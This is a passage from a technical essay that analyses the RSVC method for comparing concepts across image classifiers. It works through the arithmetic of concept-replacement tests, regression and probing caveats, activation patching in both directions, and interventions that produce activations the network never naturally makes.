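The bracket is the variance of g across the classes, weighted by class probability. A lemma in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) leads to the same expression and shows why the variance of g matters rather than its size. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a concept that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the probabilities, even if the source model predicts that concept badly.

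The approximation works well on the earlier example with three concepts and two classes, where δ was −0.35 each time:

| Concept | g for classes A and B | ½δ² × variance of g | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0133 |
| 3 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |

The KL divergence for concept 1 is about 400 times as large as for concept 3, because concept 1 has 20 times the weight and the variance depends on the square of the weight. The approximation gets worse for large errors. If the cross-model prediction of concept 1 were 1.90, twice the same-model prediction, the formula would give 0.42 and the exact value would be 0.33.

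### Why importance predicts the effect

With a linear head, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give a concept the importance

φ = u × g_c

where u is its real coefficient and g_c is the entry of g for the class in question. The change in that class's logit after a replacement is therefore

δ × g_c = (δ/u) × φ

or the relative error times the importance. In the example, concept 1 has a coefficient of 1.0 and an importance of 2, so an error of −35% lowers the logit of class A by 0.7. Concept 3 has an importance of 0.1, so the same relative error lowers it by 0.035. Neither number tells us anything that the weights and the errors didn't already contain.

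Fel and colleagues proved a related result for deletion, which replaces a coefficient with zero. At a linear head, deleting a concept lowers the class's logit by exactly u × g_c. They used this to show that integrated gradients and three other importance scores get the best possible result in tests that remove or add concepts one after another. In a test that removes random groups of concepts, the drop in the logit has a correlation of exactly 1 with the group's summed importance. These results hold for any linear head and any set of concepts, so a perfect score in such a test is not evidence about a particular network. Fel and colleagues did not consider predicted coefficients or the effect on probabilities.

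(Their appendix gives integrated gradients as half of u × g_c. The factor of ½ must be a slip, because Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores add up to the whole change in output, and with the ½ they would add up to only half of it. The slip doesn't affect the proofs, which depend only on how the concepts compare with each other.)

RSVC reports a single importance value per concept and class, so the link has to hold for averages too. Let s be the standard deviation of a concept's real coefficients over the patches. If an ordinary least-squares regression predicts them with correlation r, its errors have a standard deviation of s√(1 − r²). Suppose that the same-model predictions are nearly exact, so that δ is about as large as the cross-model error. Suppose also that s is 0.5, that there are two equally probable classes, and that the concept affects the logit of only one of them.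 The formula then gives these mean KL divergences:

| Correlation r | Weight of 2 | Weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.00045 |
| 0.50 | 0.094 | 0.00094 |

If both concepts have the same mean coefficient, the first is ten times as important as the second. On a plot of both, the first concept's KL divergence would rise as similarity fell, and the second's would look flat at zero. Kondapaneni and colleagues described the same two trends in their plots, but this table involves no images or trained network.

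A concept's importance still does not fully determine its effect, because importance is measured for one class rather than for all the classes that KL divergence covers. A feather concept might add 2 to the logit of every bird class. It would be important for "blue jay", but on a photograph where the network gives bird classes nearly all the probability, a wrong feather coefficient would hardly change the probabilities.

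Kondapaneni and colleagues also leave some doubt about what they measured, because they describe the head's output as logits in the replacement test but as "prediction probabilities" in the formula for importance. If they computed importance from probabilities, φ = u × g_c would not be exact even for the ResNets.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The head's weights determine what an error does to the logits, but not how large the error is. Measuring how well ResNet-18 can predict a ResNet-50 concept requires running a regression on images, so the similarity scores are empirical findings about the two networks. The only information the replacement test adds to those scores comes from which inputs the errors occur on.

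The inputs matter partly because the network is more confident on some than on others. With two classes, the variance of g is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between its two entries. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same error has about 25 times the effect at p = 0.5. A source model whose errors fall mostly on easy images would change the target model's probabilities very little.

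Whether the predicted class changes depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The second class overtakes the first only if δ times the difference between their entries in g favours the second class and is larger than the margin. In the example, class A lost 0.7 from the error in concept 1, when its margin was 0.5, but only 0.035 from the error in concept 3, when its margin was 0.595. Correlations and average importance don't include the margins or the signs of the errors, so match accuracy is the most informative of the three measures. Even for match accuracy, the direction of the trend is unsurprising, because larger errors will usually exceed more margins.

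To isolate the part of the result that doesn't follow from the arithmetic, one could shuffle a concept's values of δ among the patches and run the test again. Shuffling would keep the sizes of the errors the same but remove any connection with confidence and margins. If the real errors changed the class more often than the shuffled ones, the source model would be failing where the target model's decision is fragile. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report this control.

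### Correlation and the size of the error

The replacement plots show the change in correlation on one axis, but the output depends on δ, which can change while the correlation stays the same. Halving every prediction leaves concept similarity unchanged, but in the example, using half of concept 1's real coefficient would lower the logit of class A from 2.1 to 1.1, below the 1.5 of class B, and the class would change. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves the correlation unchanged, although it moves the logits on every patch. Kondapaneni and colleagues got very similar results with Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the coefficients. Spearman correlation wouldn't detect the halving either, because halving all the predictions doesn't change their ranking.

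RSVC fits its regressions to the real coefficients, so an error as crude as halving every coefficient is unlikely. But regression does shrink predictions systematically. If ordinary least-squares predictions have correlation r with the real coefficients, they recover, on average, only r² of a coefficient's distance from the mean. At r = 0.8, patches whose real coefficient is 2 standard deviations above the mean get predictions that average only 1.28 standard deviations above it. Predictions will therefore tend to be too low for patches that express a concept strongly, whichever source model the regression uses.

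The l1 penalty adds to this. In the simplest case, a single neuron predicts the concept and both are standardised. Without a penalty, the neuron's weight equals its correlation with the concept. With RSVC's formula and λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 lower. (Common software for this regression halves the squared-error term, which doubles the reduction to 0.1.) A reduction of 0.05 is about 5% of the weight for a neuron with a correlation of 0.95 and about 8% for one with a correlation of 0.6, but it doesn't change the correlation between prediction and concept. Cross-model predictions are usually weaker than same-model ones, so the penalty probably shrinks them more and enlarges δ in a way that concept similarity doesn't measure.

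A low correlation can also occur with a harmless error. Suppose a concept is present in almost every patch of a class, with a mean coefficient of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a weight of 2, so its importance is about 2. A regression with no useful signal from the source model will predict about 1.0 every time, so its predictions will barely correlate with the real coefficients. On the plot of similarity against importance, the concept would look crucial and missing from the source model. But the typical error is only 0.05, which changes the logit by 0.1.

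The error in logit units, |δ| times the spread of g across the classes, would predict the output better. At a linear head, it would predict the KL divergence so well that there would be little reason to run the replacement.

### Normalisation and earlier layers

The calculation is exact for the ResNets but probably not for the transformers. The last transformer layer that Kondapaneni and colleagues list is the final transformer block. In the standard design, a step called LayerNorm comes between that block and the classifier. It subtracts the mean of the activation's values and divides by their standard deviation. The heads of ViT-S, ViT-L, DINO and MAE therefore probably include LayerNorm.

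*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neighbouring linear layer can absorb all of LayerNorm except the division by the standard deviation, because the network has to compute the standard deviation for each input. Replacing the tail coefficient changes that standard deviation, which rescales the contributions of the nine concepts that the test was meant to leave unchanged.

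The resulting error can be large. Baroni and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, by removing the output of one attention head at a time. (Attention heads are components inside a layer, unrelated to the classification head.) They compared the true change in the correct word's logit with a linear estimate that kept the standard deviation fixed. On 1,000 text sequences, the estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm. The 49% figure won't carry over to image classifiers. The problem remains even when the error in a coefficient is small, because the change in the standard deviation is generally proportional to δ too.

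LayerNorm also makes the importance scores harder to compute accurately. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number leaves the normalised activation almost unchanged. So along the path from zero to the real coefficients, nearly all of the change in the class score happens very close to zero, and 30 steps are too few to measure it accurately. If the transformers' heads include LayerNorm, their importance scores may be unreliable, which could be one reason their replacement plots had a different structure.

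At earlier layers, the formula holds only locally. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering language models by changing their activations, measures the effect of a small change at an earlier layer by multiplying it by the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each value of the final activation depends on each value of the earlier one. The KL divergence is still about half of δ² times a variance, but the Jacobian, and therefore g, differs between inputs. The same error in a tail coefficient might then change the output on one photograph and leave it unchanged on another. Importance, which averages the sensitivity along the path from zero, need not match the sensitivity at the real coefficients.

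Fel and colleagues stress that their proofs hold only for the penultimate layer. When they tested importance scores at several depths of ResNet-50, the scores were generally more accurate towards the end of the network. The proofs don't guarantee a close link between importance and replacement effect at an early layer, so finding one there would be a discovery about the network.

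## Does a poorly predicted concept mean that the other model lacks it?

The head's weights show how a wrongly predicted coefficient changes the output, but not why the prediction was wrong. The source model may lack the concept, or the regression may have failed to find it. The best evidence that low concept similarity can mean a missing concept is an experiment in which Kondapaneni and colleagues introduced the difference themselves.

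They trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on all the bird classes of NABirds, after adding a pink square, 20 pixels wide, at a random place in some of the photographs. For the first, the "cue network", the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the Common Eider, a sea duck, which made it a useful cue for that class. For the second, the "noise network", the square appeared on 50% of the photographs of every class, so it carried no information about the species and the network should have learned to ignore it.

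In the test set, every Common Eider photograph had the square, but only in some patches. One of the cue network's concepts for the class clearly responded to the square, and the noise network's activations predicted this concept with a similarity of about zero. The predictions were too low on patches with the square and too high on plain background. Two other concepts, the duck's black and white plumage and a background of water, had very high similarity, so the altered training had not made the networks differ on every concept.

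RSVC therefore found the planted difference and correctly found no difference in at least two shared concepts. This is encouraging, but the test planted only one concept in one class, and the networks classified only about 34% of the test photographs correctly. It's also unclear whether the noise network no longer represented the square or still represented it without using it.

Networks usually retain some information about properties that their task doesn't require. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two kinds of image classifier, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to sort synthetic images by shape, texture or colour. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the irrelevant properties from the upper layers. These linear classifiers did worse than they did on an untrained network, but still better than chance. If the noise network behaved in the same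 way, it retained a faint signal for the square that the RSVC regression missed. Kondapaneni and colleagues knew which patches contained the square, so they could have trained a classifier to detect it directly from the noise network's activations, but they report no such check.

### Why a regression can miss a concept

Sometimes the other model does lack the information. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on birds and cars with one trained on birds alone. The network trained on both had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang. The regression from the bird-only network couldn't reproduce this concept and sometimes seemed to confuse the stripe with the colour blue. The bird-only network probably has no feature for racing stripes.

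But the car-trained network also became worse at predicting the bird network's concepts. One of these had something to do with sandy textures but no clear pattern, so it's hard to name any knowledge that the car-trained network lacked. The researchers chose their examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so the published cases probably look more like missing concepts than a typical poorly predicted concept does.

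A model can have many parts of a concept and still predict it badly, because the regression can only take a weighted sum of neurons, and some concepts are not weighted sums. For example, ResNet-50 has a concept for volleyball players in action, often with their hands near or above the net, which ResNet-18 predicts badly. Kondapaneni and colleagues examined the ResNet-18 neurons that contributed most to the prediction and found one that responded to nets and to balls high in the air, one for athletes in indoor gyms, and one for close-ups of nets with hands or arms. ResNet-18 therefore had many of the concept's parts, but the regression gave too high a value to close-ups of nets, as one would expect from a sum that adds something for each part even when the others are missing.

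A simple calculation shows how low the score can fall. Suppose the source model has a perfect signal for hands and a perfect signal for nets, each present independently in a share p of the patches. The target model's concept is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The best weighted sum of the two signals then has a correlation of

r = √(2p/(1 + p))

with the concept. If hands and nets each appear in half of the patches, r is 0.82. If each appears in a tenth of them, r is 0.43. The source model contains the same information in both cases, but in the second it would seem to lack the concept. For a concept that is present when exactly one of two equally common signals is present, the correlation can be zero. Hermann and Lampinen used a feature of this kind as their example of a difficult one, because a single linear layer can't extract it.

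At the penultimate layer of a ResNet, a linear regression is still a reasonable test, because the source model's head also computes a weighted sum and so can't combine hands and nets into a new signal either. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network might combine them, so a low score there would be much weaker evidence about what the source model can use.

The l1 penalty also hides some information that is spread thinly across many neurons. Under RSVC's formula with λ = 0.1, the regression sets every weight to zero if no neuron has a correlation above 0.05 with the concept. (In common software the threshold is 0.1.) If 500 independent neurons each had a correlation of 0.04 with the concept, a regression without a penalty would, with enough data, combine them into a prediction with a correlation of √(500 × 0.04²) ≈ 0.89, but the penalised regression would ignore all of them.

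Real neurons are not independent, so the contrast would rarely be this stark. But information can be spread out in this way, and a sparse regression is badly suited to a layer where it is. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) studied networks that judge the direction of a target among distractions. In later layers, individual units carried little information about the irrelevant features, but decoding from a whole layer stayed fairly accurate, particularly for the direction of the shapes flanking the target.

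Too little data makes this worse. With 80 patches, a useless neuron will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.11 with a concept, positive or negative, so useless neurons will often pass the threshold. With 3,200 patches, the typical chance correlation is about 0.02. Patches from one photograph resemble each other, so the true figures are somewhat higher. A low score for a rare bird is therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than the same score for a class with 200 training images.

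Kondapaneni and colleagues check the regression in two ways. One check shows that similarity drops under a larger penalty, but not which of the low scores at λ = 0.1 would rise under a smaller one. This would be easy to test for any single concept. If similarity on held-out patches rises as the penalty falls, the source model had the information.

The other check is the same-model score, which was much higher than the cross-model score. Both regressions use the same penalty and number of patches, so the method can evidently predict most concepts when the information is in a convenient form. But the target model's concept might depend on a few neurons there and on hundreds in the source model. The same-model score would then be high and the cross-model score low, even though both models contain the information.

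A concept may also be poorly predicted because it is an accident of the decomposition, since NMF can divide the same activations in more than one way. Odd divisions in the source model affect only direct matching between the two models' concepts. The regression usually gave a higher similarity than the best direct match at the penultimate layer of all four model pairs, so Kondapaneni and colleagues treat direct matching as a noisy lower bound.

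But the regression doesn't correct for odd ways of dividing the target model into concepts. If DINO's tail concept partly represented tails and partly reflected quirks of the 1,600 patches from which NMF extracted it, the regression from MAE would have to reproduce those quirks too.

This makes it hard to interpret the disproportionate rise in dissimilar concepts when the researchers increased the number of concepts per class (k) in steps from 5 to 20. A larger set may have room for fine details that only one of the models represents, or NMF may begin to split the activations into fragments that mean little in either model. Repeating the extraction on new photographs would help distinguish these explanations, since only real features should reappear. Until someone does this, a count of "unique" concepts depends on the choice of k as well as on the models.

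### When a concept is readable but unused

A high score does not show that the other model depends on the concept. RSVC's regression is a kind of probe, a simple model trained to read some property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network depends on it. The information may be left over from earlier processing.

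Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. DINO and MAE were also pretrained before their training on birds, so a concept may be readable in MAE because of its pretraining, even if its bird classifier doesn't use it.

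Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50, so a concept that is mostly a colour might have a high similarity score even if the source model had learned nothing. Predicting each concept from an untrained copy of the source model would give a useful baseline, which the RSVC paper lacks.

One of Kondapaneni and colleagues' own results suggests caution. They trained a ResNet-18 on NABirds without the 169 classes of waterbirds, then retrained only its last layer on all the classes. Its accuracy was 25%, against 34% for the network trained on every bird. To the researchers' surprise, these two networks had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than two networks that differed only in their random seed. Features learned from other birds may have been good enough to predict most of the waterbird concepts but not to classify the birds.

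Information can be present in a model's final layer without reaching its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a language model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. A linear probe on the final layer, one step before the output, found the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the researchers trained the probe on these error trials, while the model's own output layer has to serve every task.

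Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much a probe and a model rely on the same features. They took a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation by a few active concepts. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

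Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Part of this gap comes from how the features were selected, because the shared ones had to score well on sensitivity to the output. The gap was also smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. The overlap figure is more useful for RSVC because it implies that a good readout can rely largely on features that hardly affect the answer.

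Readability can also understate a layer's role. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles, then copied parts of its activations from one image to another. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe could read the count only weakly from the objects' activations, yet copying them could change the answer. The class token, from which RSVC takes its activations, affected the answer only in the final layers, although a probe could read the count from it well before then. RSVC's choice of the last layer therefore looks sensible, since scores from a middle layer could overstate or understate a concept's effect on the answer.

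A replacement test never runs the source model's head, so it can't show whether MAE uses the information it has about blue jay tails. Testing that would require removing the information from MAE's activations and seeing whether MAE's own answers change. Tiwari and colleagues describe earlier work that did this in language models, called amnesic probing, which found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a task depends on the property being probed.

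### Translating activations and matching concepts

Even if two models both contain and use the same information, they may divide it into different concepts. Dhimoila and colleagues give exact definitions for this case. Each model has an encoder E, which turns an activation x into a list of concept coefficients, and a decoder D, which turns the list back into an activation. For the same input, with model 2 as the source and model 1 as the target, the two properties are:

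- **Translation:** D₁(E₂(x₂)) ≈ x₁. The source model's coefficients, passed through the target model's decoder, give the target model's activation.
- **Concept consistency:** E₂(x₂) ≈ E₁(x₁). Each numbered concept has the same coefficient in both models.

Translation is equivalent to having equal lists of coefficients if each autoencoder reconstructs its own activations perfectly and no two different lists decode to the same activation. Perfect reconstruction means that x₁ equals D₁(E₁(x₁)). If translation also holds, E₂(x₂) and E₁(x₁) decode to the same activation, so the lists are equal. Conversely, equal lists decode to the same activation, so translation holds.

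Sparse autoencoders break the second condition because they have many more concepts than an activation has numbers, eight times as many in this study. Suppose the tail is concept 3 in the first model and concept 7 in the second. The first model's decoder can learn the tail direction at both positions. Translation then works well, even though the tail has a different concept number in each model.

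The InterVenchA benchmark measures the two properties separately. For concept consistency, it trains a classifier on a few of one model's coefficients and applies the same weights to the same-numbered coefficients of the other model. It also deletes the concepts that matter for one task or group of classes and checks whether the same deletion works in the other model without damaging the rest. The translation score uses versions of these tests based on the concepts' directions, along with two measures of how good the translated activations are. For three vision models on ImageNet (a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP), the scores depended heavily on what the autoencoders had been trained to do:

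| Training, in addition to reconstruction | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for translation brought a little concept consistency with it. Training for concept consistency left translation where it was without any training for alignment. (That starting point is above zero only because one of the five parts of the translation score gives substantial credit even to unaligned autoencoders.)

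RSVC's regression is closer to translation, and direct matching is closer to concept consistency. If MAE predicted a DINO concept well but had no single matching concept, it would be sensible to conclude that MAE has the information but organises it differently.

Direct comparison can miss almost all the concepts that two models share. Dhimoila and colleagues showed this with artificial data, generating two sets of activations from known factors, 8 shared and 24 private to each set. Separately trained autoencoders recovered every private factor and reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. But they placed a shared factor at the same position only 2.5% of the time, so comparing the lists position by position would have suggested that almost nothing was shared. Crosscoders can also mislabel a shared concept as unique to one model. Training for translation raised the figure for the autoencoders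 to 97.5% and kept 98.8% of the private factors. It brought consistency here but not in the real vision models, probably because these autoencoders had no more concepts than the activations had dimensions.

People recognise matching concepts less reliably than one might expect from the benchmark scores. In the human study, eight colleagues and relatives of the researchers made 2,063 choices between a matching concept and a random one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose correctly 66.5% of the time when a classifier based on the concept transferred well between models, 58.6% when it transferred badly, and 51.7% for autoencoders not trained for alignment. Results varied far more between concepts than between participants, so some matches must have been much easier to see than others. Anyone who compares two models' top images by eye will probably overlook many concepts that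 the models share.

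## When does a change in output show that a concept matters causally?

The test's two runs differ only in DINO's tail coefficients, so if the output changes, the tail coefficient in a rebuilt activation affects the scores from DINO's head. Showing that DINO relies on the tail when it classifies photographs of blue jays takes more evidence, because that claim is about the intact network on natural inputs. The effect must also appear in DINO's original activations and on whole photographs, and it must not come from a combination of coefficients that DINO never produces.

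It is also hard to interpret a replacement that has no effect. If MAE predicted the tail coefficients perfectly, replacing them would change nothing, even if DINO couldn't recognise a blue jay without its tail. The test measures how much the output depends on the part of a concept that the source model fails to predict, so an important concept that both models share will look unimportant.

Activation patching, a common experiment on language models, has the same limit. It copies some activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts about the country a person leads, one naming Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden. Copying activations between them reveals components that process the person's identity, but not the components that make the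 answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

Even when the coefficient affects the output, the effect may not involve the tail. The label "tail" comes from the patches with the highest coefficients, but the output may have changed on other patches. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network are not always those on which that part is useful, so they choose example images by how much the part contributed to a particular answer. In a replacement test, one could similarly look at the patches on which the predicted class changed. If those patches showed branches and sky, it would be wrong to say that DINO's output depends on the tail, even though it depends on the coefficient.

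### Joint effects and redundancy

The published test replaces one concept and keeps the real coefficients of the other nine, which may be enough to preserve the answer. Suppose class A leads class B by 0.5 in logits, and replacing either of two concepts lowers that lead by 0.3. (For simplicity, the same-model predictions are perfect and the other concepts have no effect.)

| Coefficients of the two concepts | Lead of class A | Class |
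|---|---|---|
| Both real | 0.5 | A |
| One real, one predicted | 0.2 | A |
| Both predicted | −0.1 | B |

Replacing either concept alone leaves class A ahead, so both concepts look unimportant by match accuracy. A reverse test would start from predicted coefficients for every concept and restore one real column at a time. Class B would initially lead by 0.1, and restoring either concept would put class A ahead by 0.2, so both concepts would look important. The two results are compatible because class A wins as long as at least one of the two columns is real.

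Larger errors produce the opposite pattern. If each replacement lowered the lead by 0.6, replacing either concept alone would change the class to B. Replacing both would put B ahead by 0.7, and restoring one would still leave B ahead by 0.1. Both concepts would look important in the published test and unimportant in the reverse test.

If the loss is spread over all ten concepts, both tests can miss it. Ten losses of 0.06 add up to 0.6, enough to overturn class A's lead of 0.5. But replacing only one concept leaves class A ahead by 0.44, and restoring only one leaves class B ahead by 0.04. This may be common among concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, which Kondapaneni and colleagues say account for most of the difference between models.

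Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry between the two directions of activation patching, noising and denoising. Noising copies activations from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which activations are necessary to maintain the original behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the original run into the altered one, and shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a component needs two inputs at once (an AND gate), noising reveals both inputs and denoising reveals neither. The reverse is true if either input is enough (an OR gate).

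The published replacement test corresponds to noising, with the predictions from MAE serving as the altered run. If the class stays the same when predictions replace the tail's real coefficients, those coefficients were not necessary while the other nine columns were real. Restoring them might still have been sufficient to recover the original class if all ten columns had been predictions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They searched for important connections between components, once by noising and once by denoising. They classed the connections they found only by noising as AND, those they found only by denoising as OR, and those they found both ways as additive. Then they removed one or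 two connections leading into the same component.

Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for additive connections the second removal added considerably more damage. These results follow partly from how the connections were sorted, because noising misses exactly those whose removal has little effect. Less predictably, OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, whereas AND connections tended to join components with different functions. If image classifiers are similar, two concepts for the same body part, such as a tail seen from two angles, are the most likely to hide each other's importance.

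Chen and colleagues recommend running both directions, which takes little extra work. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on further training of language models, also combines them. Testing every combination of connections would soon become impossible in a language model, but RSVC has only ten concepts per class, so there are 1,024 combinations to test.

At the linear head of a ResNet, testing every combination of concepts takes almost no extra work. The head adds up the concepts' contributions, so the logits for every combination can be calculated from those for the ten single replacements. The AND and OR patterns in the examples above come entirely from choosing the highest-scoring class. Each concept contributes 0.3 in logits whether the test replaces it or restores it. With only two classes, the KL divergence for a single concept is also about 0.011 in both directions. But replacing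 both concepts gives a KL divergence of 0.044, about twice the sum of the separate effects, so the KL divergences for single concepts can't be added to get their combined effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits for similar reasons. If we measure accuracy, an influential component can look irrelevant because it doesn't push the answer over a threshold, or a component that happens to do so can seem solely responsible. Probabilities are continuous, but how much they change still depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one case and by 40 in another. For the two concepts above, the change in lead would have shown that both matter, in either direction.

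Adding up single effects is unreliable at an earlier layer, because later layers can respond to the change. Some language models have backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If later layers of an image classifier compensated to the same degree, a concept that contributes 1.0 to the lead would appear to contribute 0.3.

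One can also test whether a group of concepts is sufficient to produce a behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, sets every component outside a chosen group to zero and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. For RSVC, one could restore the original coefficients of the few concepts that seem nearly unique to the target model and use predicted coefficients for the rest. If this brought back most of the original answers, those few concepts would account for most of the effect of the mismatch. If it didn't, the many smaller mismatches would be the better explanation.

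### Rebuilt activations and enlarged patches

Everything so far concerns the head's response to UW, the activation that RSVC rebuilds from ten concepts. The decomposition leaves out the rest of the real activation, and Kondapaneni and colleagues report very different errors for their six models:

| Model | Decomposition | Reconstruction error, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | NMF | 176.2 |
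| ResNet-50 | NMF | 205.5 |
| ViT-S | Semi-NMF | 926.9 |
| ViT-L | Semi-NMF | 1,650.8 |
| DINO | Semi-NMF | 191.0 |
| MAE | Semi-NMF | 656.5 |

They acknowledge that this variation may explain some of their similarity results. The errors depend on the scale of each model's activations, so the table doesn't rank how well the models were rebuilt, even though ViT-L's error is nine times ResNet-18's. Multiplying all of a model's activations by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would leave every class score the same but increase the error at least tenfold. The length of the activation may also affect the error, since ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers at this layer and ResNet-18 has 512. The table doesn't give the error formula or the size of the original activations, so readers can't convert the errors into percentages.

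Even percentages wouldn't show how the missing part affects the decision. With a linear head, the intact network's lead is the lead on the rebuilt activation plus the missing part's contribution. In the example with two concepts, class A led by 0.5 on the rebuilt activation. If the missing part adds 1.0 in favour of A, the intact network's lead is 1.5, and replacing both concepts would still leave a lead of 0.9. If the missing part favours B by 0.4, the intact network's lead is only 0.1 and replacing either concept would change the class, but the test would give the same result as in the first case.

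A simple repair would be to add the missing part, A − UW, back to the activation after each replacement. At a linear head, the replacement would then change the logits by the same amount as before, but it would start from the network's own decision. The repair is imperfect, because the missing part may itself contain information about the tail, which the replacement would leave untouched. (Sparse dictionaries such as crosscoders also leave a part of the activation unexplained.)

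The inputs differ from natural ones too. RSVC enlarges each patch 3.5 times in both directions, so a tail that takes up a corner of the photograph may fill the whole input. The models were trained on random crops, which makes such patches less unlike their training images. But a patch of tail contains no head or crest, so DINO's score for "blue jay" may exceed its scores for other classes by much less than it does on the whole bird. A replacement that changes the predicted class of a patch might then leave the predicted class of the photograph unchanged.

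RSVC's existing tools would allow a test on whole photographs, because the least-squares step that finds coefficients for new patches, with the concepts W fixed, works for any activation. The test would require checking that concepts extracted from patches also reconstruct whole photographs reasonably well, and that a regression trained on patches still predicts the photographs' coefficients.

Achtibat and colleagues avoid rebuilding by treating individual channels of the network as concepts. They can then switch a channel off while the otherwise intact network processes a whole image. They use this to check whether a suspected shortcut, a feature that merely tends to accompany a class in the training data, is decisive for the network's answer. However, a single channel may be harder to interpret than a concept that combines many channels.

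### Combinations that the network never produces

A replacement can also combine coefficients in a way that never occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is almost unavoidable when experiments swap single coordinates between natural activations.

Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Swaps always stay within the natural set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. With any other convex shape, an experiment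 that tries enough swaps will eventually leave the natural set.

In RSVC the departure is probably smaller, because the new coefficient is a prediction for the same patch. Regression pulls predictions towards the mean, and if the usual combinations of coefficients filled a disc, moving one coordinate towards the centre would stay inside it. But this doesn't help when two concepts almost always occur together. If the coefficients for the tail and for blue feathers were nearly equal on every patch, replacing a tail coefficient of 3 with 1 would create a combination that DINO never produces.

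Grant and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations from natural ones in Llama-family language models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions in activation space to swap between inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder result is the most relevant to RSVC, because that intervention only rebuilds activations and doesn't replace any concept. Grant and colleagues point out that a departure from natural activations doesn't by itself invalidate a method's conclusions.

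They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the researcher's claim is about. The simplest case is a change v to the activation h that the next layer's weights W map to zero, so that W(h + v) = Wh. The same departure can be harmless for a claim about a layer's output but harmful for a claim about how the layer computes it.

A linear head can't respond to an unusual combination with a new mechanism, but the experiment can still be misleading, as another example from Grant and colleagues shows. Take a head that multiplies four values by 1, −1, ½ and ½, adds the results and decides by the sign. Suppose the first two values are always equal in natural activations, so they cancel and only the last two affect the decision. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1. Replacing its second value with 3, from another natural activation, gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which scores −1. The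 decision changes only because the first two values no longer cancel, which never happens in natural activations.

Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and it would make both concepts look more important than they are. Replacing them together would reveal the problem. In the example, changing the first two values to 3 gives a score of 1 again.

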